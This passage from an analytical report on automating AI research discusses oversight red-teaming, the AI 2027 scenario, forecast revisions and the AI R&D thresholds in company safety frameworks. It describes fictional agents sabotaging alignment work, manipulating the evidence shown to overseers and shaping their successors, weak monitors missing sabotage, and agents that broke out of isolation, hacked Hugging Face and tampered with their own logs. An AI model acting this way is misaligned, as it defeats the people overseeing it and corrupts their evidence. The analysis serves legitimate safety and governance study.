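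In AI research, a planted flaw could be a bug in the code, a test set that overlaps with the training data, or an experiment plan that can't answer the question it was designed for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a related exercise, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the research and checks whether its oversight would catch this. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, that exercise mainly tests automated monitors. To test people, the company has to record whether a person or an AI reviewer caught each flaw. It should also give people some of the flawed work without an AI reviewer's comments, because otherwise a good score may be due entirely to the AI.

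The results can easily overstate how careful reviewers are, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories through methadone clinics. They concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests than with routine ones. Planted flaws therefore have to look like ordinary work, which is difficult when a reviewer knows an agent's usual mistakes.

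Planting many flaws can also make reviewers seem better at catching real ones than they are. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers looking for target objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If a company plants a flaw in every tenth code change, its reviewers may catch most of them and still miss real flaws that turn up once in a thousand changes. Planting fewer makes the test more realistic but leaves the company with little data. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted flaws (80%), their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

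The score covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. The company also has to weigh it against how often reviewers reject sound work. It needs a secure list of the planted flaws and someone to remove each one before it reaches a real model.

A reviewer may find a flaw without changing what happens, as the Princeton-led trial showed. The company should therefore count a planted flaw as caught only if the reviewer's objection stops or changes the work. For decisions it has promised to leave to people, it should plant whole proposals that deserve rejection, such as a plan to scale up a method whose gains are no larger than the noise.

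When a choice has no wrong answer to plant, the company could copy the coin flip from Anthropic's experiment by having agents recommend one of two acceptable designs at random and counting how often each researcher follows the recommendation. A rate close to 50% would mean that the researcher is choosing, and a rate close to 100% would mean that the agent is. The company should tell researchers that it runs such tests, but not when, and should use them only for small experiments.

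## How AI 2027 and other scenarios describe the change

Planted flaws and random recommendations test a company as it is today. Several groups have tried to describe how the handover could continue. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account, a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. The story shows which steps they thought someone would have to decide on and which they thought would simply follow, though it can't show that any of them will happen.

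### What each agent takes over

OpenBrain builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. For each stage, AI 2027 estimates a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress goes with AI help than with people alone. At a multiplier of 3, a week of research with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it.

| Model and date in the story | What it takes over | What people still do | Progress multiplier |
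|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | Well-specified coding tasks | Choose the research, cut the work into small pieces, manage the agent closely | 1.5, later 2 |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | Much of the design and running of experiments | Decide what to study, each managing a team of agents | 3 |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | All coding, and by summer most of the research | Manage agents and supply research judgement, until most have little to add | 4, rising to 25 by August |
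| Agent-4, September 2027 | Research as a whole, cybersecurity, the design of its successor | Try to follow the work and approve the largest steps | 50 |

These multipliers apply only to progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to growing computing power, so they estimate that Agent-3's fourfold speed-up roughly doubles the overall pace of progress.

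In AI 2027, people hand over execution first. By March 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI model Agent-3, which together do as much coding as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. People then hand over some of the review because they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, and Agent-2 helps them supervise it. Later, copies of Agent-3 read every line of code that Agent-4 writes, although Agent-4 is far more capable and knows how to look good to them.

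In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff hand over direction-setting to the AIs gradually. In January 2027, Agent-2's research taste, its sense of what to study next and which experiments to run, is at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain scientists. By June, the best human researchers still contribute some taste and planning, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Most of the other researchers can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging. By September, the staff can barely follow the research, and their role resembles that of a company's board of directors.

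### What people in the story decide

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders choose automation as a strategy. They focus on models that are good at AI research because they want to outpace their rivals, and they commit to this again with Agent-2. In this they resemble OpenAI, which has set a target date for building an automated researcher.

Most of the other explicit choices people make in AI 2027 before September 2027 concern secrecy, security and sales. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, the President decides against nationalising the company, and in July OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Having Agent-2 supervise Agent-3 and putting Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity are choices about delegation, but the story covers both only briefly, and nobody votes on whether people should stop steering the research. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the cybersecurity job "a natural choice" for Agent-4,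 given its hacking skill and the danger of Chinese infiltration.

Evidence against Agent-4 then builds up gradually. Copies of it do better on some alignment tasks when noise disrupts their processing, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Each finding could be normal on its own, but together they lead the alignment researchers to write a memo. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. The leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

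After someone leaks the memo, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The story's two endings diverge at this vote. It is also the first formal decision on whether the AI should go on doing the research, and it comes only after evidence of misalignment. By then, the worried researchers argue, the whole project depends on Agent-4. A vote in spring to keep people in charge would have preserved work they could still do, but in October it would mean going back to a weaker system, with staff who had contributed little since June.

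In the ending where the race continues, OpenBrain also makes explicit decisions about delegation. In November it deploys Agent-5 internally "after some debate" and then gives it more autonomy. But Agent-4 designed Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 arranges what evidence the committee sees, so the committee's authority is almost entirely formal.

In AI 2027, research becomes autonomous gradually, under a strategy that the company's leaders chose openly. The scenario shows no decision to make the research autonomous, only a later one about whether to reverse the change. This is only weak evidence about real companies, because a story that covers two years in a few dozen pages leaves out most meetings. A real company might hold a meeting about handing its cybersecurity to an AI system. Still, AI 2027 describes a sequence that its authors found plausible, and nobody in it has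 to approve the whole change.

### How a century of research becomes a year

The multipliers after March 2027 come from a supplement to the scenario, *Takeoff Forecast*, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) ask how long AI would take to get from coding better than people to doing everything better. They define four milestones, estimate how long people alone would need to get from each to the next with a fixed supply of computing power, and divide that time by the progress multiplier.

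| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next (80% range) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

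A company has a superhuman coder if 5% of its computing power could run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its top coder. Those tasks include running an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding to prioritize it. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, so between these two milestones AI becomes able to set the direction of research as well as execute it. The two abilities may arrive closer together than these definitions imply. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, two of the group's forecasters expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company.

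The four-year estimate for this step combines four possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of the job. They give a 25% chance that it lacks only training that people could set up in about two years, and a 30% chance that the missing training would also need much more computing power and take about five years. They assign the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as an architecture that learns too slowly from limited data, which would also take people about five years to overcome.

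If the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout, four years of human research would take

4 / 5 = 0.8 years

and if it were 25 from the beginning,

4 / 25 = 0.16 years

The true figure should lie between these, because the multiplier rises as the AI improves. If it rose evenly with the progress made, the step would take

4 / (25 − 5) × ln(25 / 5) = 0.32 years

The authors' simulation, which includes the chance that the step takes no time, gives a median of 0.3 years, or less than four months. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, which made its own versions of the authors' models, gave 0.55 years.

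With high multipliers, even large disagreements about difficulty have little effect on the date. If people alone needed ten years for this step, the same formula would give about ten months. The central estimates for all three steps add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast compresses into roughly one year. But the range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, which is so wide that it gives almost no indication of how long the step would take. In a note added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

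### The bet against Amdahl's law

Critics have called AI 2027 a bet against Amdahl's law, the rule that tasks nobody can speed up limit the gain from speeding up the others. By this rule, research can go 25 times faster only if the tasks that stay at their old speed took less than 4% of the time before automation, and 250 times faster only if they took less than 0.4%. At 2,000 times faster, a year's progress would take about four and a half hours, so any task that had to wait overnight for a result would be too slow.

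Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, describes a broader form of the objection in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Sceptics expect limited computing power to slow AI progress, and things like factory construction and regulation to slow AI's spread through the economy. If they are right on both counts, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and then improves a little more, in a cycle that lasts decades.

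Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that their multipliers already allow for such bottlenecks. They guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research only fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. But if coding takes half of researchers' time, the share Thomas Kwa considers typical, then by Amdahl's law research would speed up only about twofold. For faster coding alone to speed up research fivefold, coding would have to take about 81% of researchers' time.

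Part of their explanation for the difference is that a company would reorganise its work. It now runs many projects in parallel, partly so that one team can use the computers for experiments while another writes code. If writing code took almost no time, the company could give more of its computing power to its most promising projects. For the later milestones, their explanation is that AI would also take over the judgement that had become the slow part. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that researchers with better taste choose better experiments and learn more from them. They still expect computing power to limit progress. In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold.

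The reply is fairly convincing for the early multipliers. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, and engineers at Anthropic have already changed their mix, using much more code for each hour of other work. The reply is less convincing for the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, which depend on good judgement replacing experiments on a scale nobody has observed. On TasteVal, the test of research judgement by Jaffe and Sherburn, the best model needed a little under half the computing time of the best human attempt, a much smaller saving than the forecast requires. The wait for training runs is a further obstacle. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest a company could avoid some of it by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though they say it is unclear how far this could go.

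On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved some way towards its critics by publishing a new model with a smaller speed-up from AI before full automation. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that the new forecast puts the key milestones about three years later and superintelligence in 2034.

A gradual handover could be at least as likely even if AI speeds up research less at first. If AI speeds up research only modestly while people still do part of it, but greatly once they do none, more of the gain comes from the last tasks people delegate. A company would have more time to prepare before delegating those tasks, but it would also gain more by doing so.

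### How the scenario has fared

For most of its first year, AI 2027's timeline looked too fast. When the new model came out, The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his prediction was now around 2030. He added that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. In February 2026 he and Lifland graded their predictions for 2025 and, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), found that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months.

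In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly but changed how they made them. They had relied on METR's time horizons, although nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to estimate coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI, and to extrapolate it using the doubling time of uplift − 1. If engineers work twice as fast with AI, uplift − 1 is 1, so they would work three times as fast after one doubling and five times as fast after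 two.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR assessed AI R&D at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before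 2028.

Forecasts that move by years within months deserve caution, whichever way they move. Lifland and his colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Their forecasts also depend heavily on one assessment of one company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So outsiders can't check the evidence that bears most directly on Amdahl's law. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

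In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that real research tasks are messier than benchmarks, and that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 implies. Records of real work are a valuable check on benchmarks, but changes in what researchers delegate can distort these records.

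Naam and METR may both be right. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. A company could also double its pace with agents that rarely finish a long task by themselves, as long as people corrected them often enough.

FutureSearch's forecasters expected the superhuman coder to take longer than AI 2027 projected because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. FutureSearch now finds many of the scenario's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. The progress it describes may well prove too fast for 2025 and too slow for late 2026.

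### Why the dates cannot settle who is in control

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in the month AI 2027 gives, that wouldn't confirm its account of how people lose control. A correct date supports that account only if the date would have been less likely under a different account. Two companies could both reach a multiplier of 25 in August 2027, with the same graph of AI progress, even if people at one choose the questions and regularly reject the agents' results while people at the other sign summaries they haven't read.

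In the Q3.5 update, Lifland and colleagues describe the superhuman AI researcher milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In practice a company can use both, so AI could reach the milestone while people still make the important decisions. People could also stop making those decisions before AI reaches it, because a careless company could adopt the work of agents as far below this level as those in the Princeton-led trial.

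AI 2027's account of whether humans keep control of AI depends on three other claims: that monitors weaker than the systems they watch will miss sabotage, that warning signs will look harmless one at a time, and that companies will see a competitor two months behind as reason enough to continue. Evidence for or against these claims comes from incident reports and from what companies do after a warning.

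Chan, Winter and colleagues describe one such incident, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents tests of hacking ability to complete in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This makes the story's claim that agents may work around their monitors more credible. However, the incident did not involve an AI system shaping its successor, and it doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had decided to let agents steer its research.

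The account in AI 2027 could still hold even if its dates are wrong. If the superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2032 instead, a company could still delegate the same work in the same order. Its staff would have longer to notice the pattern, but they might also forget more about how to do the work themselves.

Mowshowitz lists several separate meanings of "timeline", including the time until AI has a certain ability and the time until people are functionally out of the loop in AI R&D. He doubts that there will be a single yes-or-no decision, and expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. He still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return. People may be able to identify such a point only afterwards, so there is reason to decide in advance what would count as being close to it.

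### Routes without a villain

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) raises a similar worry with much less narrative. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper gives no month for the arrival of a superhuman researcher, and the mechanism it describes depends on the amount of research labour, not on AI systems that scheme.

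Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such a company employs now. After full automation, even the current rate of efficiency improvements would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. To show why numbers matter, they argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

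They treat the bottleneck objection as unsettled. In a theoretical model they cite, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks resisted automation. But nobody has good data on which tasks those would be or how much they would delay the rest. They conclude that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

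In this account, people lose control mainly by gradually becoming less involved in research, so that they lose both the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. This is close to the gradual handoff that Pistillo and his colleagues describe, and to AI 2027 up to the summer of 2027. In both, people could stop making the decisions even without a misaligned Agent-4, although misalignment would make the consequences far worse. Full autonomy might never arrive if some tasks that are hard to automate stay that way.

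Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the change inside one company, and its evidence is consistent with several futures. If progress stalls, or if people stay better at choosing problems and judging results, agents could do nearly all of the execution without research becoming autonomous. If people's advantage keeps shrinking, the company's experience of one human bottleneck after another suggests that research would drift into autonomy. The main place for an explicit decision is a pause, which Anthropic expects it would join if its rivals did. As in AI 2027, that decision would be whether to stop something already under way.

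Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments ask about the decision earlier, by requiring companies to report both how they decide whether to expand internal use of AI systems for research and where those systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. By the spring of 2027, OpenBrain could have reported in detail where its systems took part in such decisions. It would also have had a record of which models it used and when, but apparently no procedure for deciding how much of the research they should do.

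## What company thresholds for AI research capability catch and miss

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a published safety framework with an AI R&D threshold, a level of AI research capability at which the company must add safeguards or analysis. If a company delegates research one task at a time, its people could lose control of the research before it reaches such a threshold, because the thresholds mostly concern how capable AI is or how fast it improves, while delegation changes who makes the decisions.

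### Three companies' definitions

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company crosses the threshold if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also crosses the threshold if it finds "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons probably related to automated research. Pistillo quotes equivalent wording from OpenAI, which evaluates "the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research", and Google DeepMind, which looks for AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

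OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one level for AI that speeds up research and a higher one for AI that takes it over. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier pace, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | High: the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress |
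| AI replaces researchers | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five on cost | Critical: a superhuman research agent exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |
| Main evidence | Tests, staff surveys and measures of the pace of progress | Tests on research and engineering tasks | Early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
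| What follows | Risk reports with outside review, and a list of safety projects | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A review of the safety case before release, and for large-scale internal use |

The OpenAI column may become outdated. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

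The companies also set their thresholds at different levels. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would cross its threshold, but OpenAI would still be well short of the fivefold pace in its Critical level.

Anthropic's doubling is more demanding than it may sound. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so that its effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

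9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year

Anthropic stresses that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort needn't bring twice the progress. A forum post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, offers a rough conversion. If AI makes research labour L times as productive, and limited computing power cancels a share t of the gain, then

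pace of AI progress = 3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + (L − 1) × (1 − t))

The 2/5 is a guess at how much of AI progress comes from software research. With L = 3 and t = 1/4, the pace is 1.6 times normal. With L = 4, it is 1.9 times normal, or somewhat less if t grows with L, as predicted in the post. When Anthropic polled its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. By this rough estimate, they could have been right while the company stayed below its threshold.

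### What crossing commits a company to

OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model still under development reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

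Anthropic's rules are less clear-cut, because its policy separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with maximum access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models don't have dangerous goals, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

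Anthropic's plan is a list of projects, including ambitious research on security, a record of all critical AI development activity, which AI systems search for problems, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and better internal attempts to break the company's safeguards. Anthropic had carried out part of this list before it crossed the threshold. It had launched the security research by April 2026, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached its goal for testing safeguards on 6 October.

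Crossing the threshold does change some of Anthropic's obligations. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see the full version. Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their precautions.

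Neither promise covers the case where a competitor is close behind and careless, which is roughly the situation OpenBrain's leaders face when they keep using Agent-4. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy doesn't require it to. Nathan Calvin objects that the 2026 rewrite abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin also complains that a separate compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company, where agents do its research.

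### From an entry-level researcher to the pace of progress

Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, had no AI R&D threshold. The company added one in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at Anthropic. The upper threshold was the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. At that time the policy was still binding in its own right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

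Anthropic's models soon came close to the lower part. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it wrote that models might not be far from AI R&D-4 if they had very good scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. But Anthropic (2026) added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

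If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic didn't want to depend on a subjective judgement that the model was below the threshold, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. This is a sensible approach when tests can no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

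Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3.0 no longer mentioned an entry-level researcher, and the new threshold included AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity, so Anthropic specified progress in version 3.1, in April. In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it sped up research a great deal but something else slowed the research down.

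Suppose the growth of computing power stalls, so that AI would progress at half its old pace without help from agents, and the agents then double the pace, restoring it to its old level. Half of all progress now depends on AI, yet the company is nowhere near the threshold. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that if the two effects keep cancelling out, there is no reason to expect acceleration. This makes the threshold reasonable for predicting an explosion, but if people lost control of research that was advancing at an ordinary speed, the company might not cross the pace part of its threshold.

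The changes made one test harder to meet and arguably made another easier. To meet the replacement test, a model must now be able to replace every researcher at Anthropic, whereas before it only had to be able to replace one entry-level employee. Automation can meet the pace test even if many people keep their jobs. Because that test covers acceleration Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes, the company can cross the threshold before the acceleration has happened.

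Anthropic did so in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had to describe its risks in a prospectus, and the 2 November version said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amendment on 10 November said Anthropic had now determined that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. On 9 November, its technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

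Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The older kind of threshold rated only one model at a time, so it would have missed the latter, and Anthropic's answer in November would have been no.

Anthropic may still have been late to say that it had crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before the company said so, and its teams could keep delegating in the meantime. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a lot of other internal data, so its disagreement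 carries more weight than an outsider's would. However, deciding whether the threshold has been crossed requires judgement, and the evidence in July may have supported either answer.

### How delegation can get past a threshold

The most obvious gap is that a threshold for full automation can miss partial automation. In the earlier example of a project with ten equal tasks, agents that do nine of them raise the pace more than fivefold. Yet the model would fail a test for full replacement because it can't do the tenth. The same model could leave a company with one researcher approving work that nine others used to do.

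In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. METR objected in its May 2026 review that this argument ignored substantial acceleration before full automation, which could also contribute to the danger. Version 3.4's pace test partly answers this objection, but only if the acceleration is large enough to double overall progress.

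The same review shows what can happen when companies run out of decisive tests. Once a model passes most of its developer's research tasks, those tasks are little help in judging whether it could replace a researcher, and the developer has to ask its staff. METR criticised the design of Anthropic's staff survey and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small sample. METR recommended that Anthropic also report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

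METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had to rely on the report alone. Evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's agreement is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but much less so about the procedure, because Anthropic had to decide in February, when some of the supporting evidence didn't exist yet.

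A capability test also doesn't measure how much a company relies on the model being tested. Suppose a model scores below the threshold in January, when a hundred copies run experiments that people have chosen. By June, ten thousand copies of the same model choose the experiments, review each other's code and write the summaries that managers approve. If the company repeated the test, the model would get the same score. Anthropic's pace test might detect the change, but only if the agents were good enough to double the rate of progress. Agents that did mediocre research, like those in the Princeton-led trial, could take over every decision without speeding up progress.

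Another of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to measuring delegation. It applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where such systems could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A company could cross this threshold without building a new model, just by giving an existing one more access. It would then need a strong argument that the AI won't commit sabotage. That argument would still hold if an honest agent had quietly come to choose all the research questions, so this threshold also doesn't measure who makes those choices.

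Timing creates another gap. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report describes the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. If a team hands its code review to agents the day after one report's cut-off date, the next report might not cover this for about seven months:

6 months between reports + 1 month between cut-off and publication = 7 months

On Anthropic's own index, the share of AI R&D that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in only six months. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But that duty depends on how risky a particular model is, and a team that gives an old model one more task will rarely think this has changed the model's risk.

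The reports must also cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This is the policy's clearest trigger based on how the company uses AI, and a company worried about drift should want to know whether it is using AI this way. The word "fully" weakens the trigger, because the company could say it doesn't apply if someone formally signs off on each project.

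OpenAI has traditionally tied its reviews to releases. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* promises to publish findings with each frontier model release, which leaves out whatever happens between releases. The company has added earlier checks since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing the detailed framework then.

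OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in a closed research environment, then gives it to employees for practical work, and then releases it to people outside the company. The model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

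The review before internal use is an improvement for this purpose because it happens before employees can delegate anything to the model. But each model passes that point only once, and employees could then give it more and more of the research without it entering a new stage. Monitoring might catch an agent that misbehaves, but it would have nothing to flag if the agent did what its users asked, even if they asked it to make their decisions for them.

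Broad promises about self-improvement have a similar weakness. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes a September statement in which OpenAI said that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. A company could keep that promise in good faith and still reach fully autonomous self-improvement, because no team that delegated one more task would have been pursuing it.

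Anthropic is trying a rule that directly restricts how a model is used. For the first 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it won't use the model for research aimed at building more powerful ones, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. Safety research is exempt. Unlike a capability score, this rule is easy to check from access records, and it gives people two weeks to study the model before it is used to develop its successor. After those two weeks, the rule doesn't limit what research people may delegate to the model.

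### What researchers think of red lines

A regulator could try to fix these problems by setting a firmer threshold. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and most of the rest were academics. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, how companies would use such systems, and how to respond.

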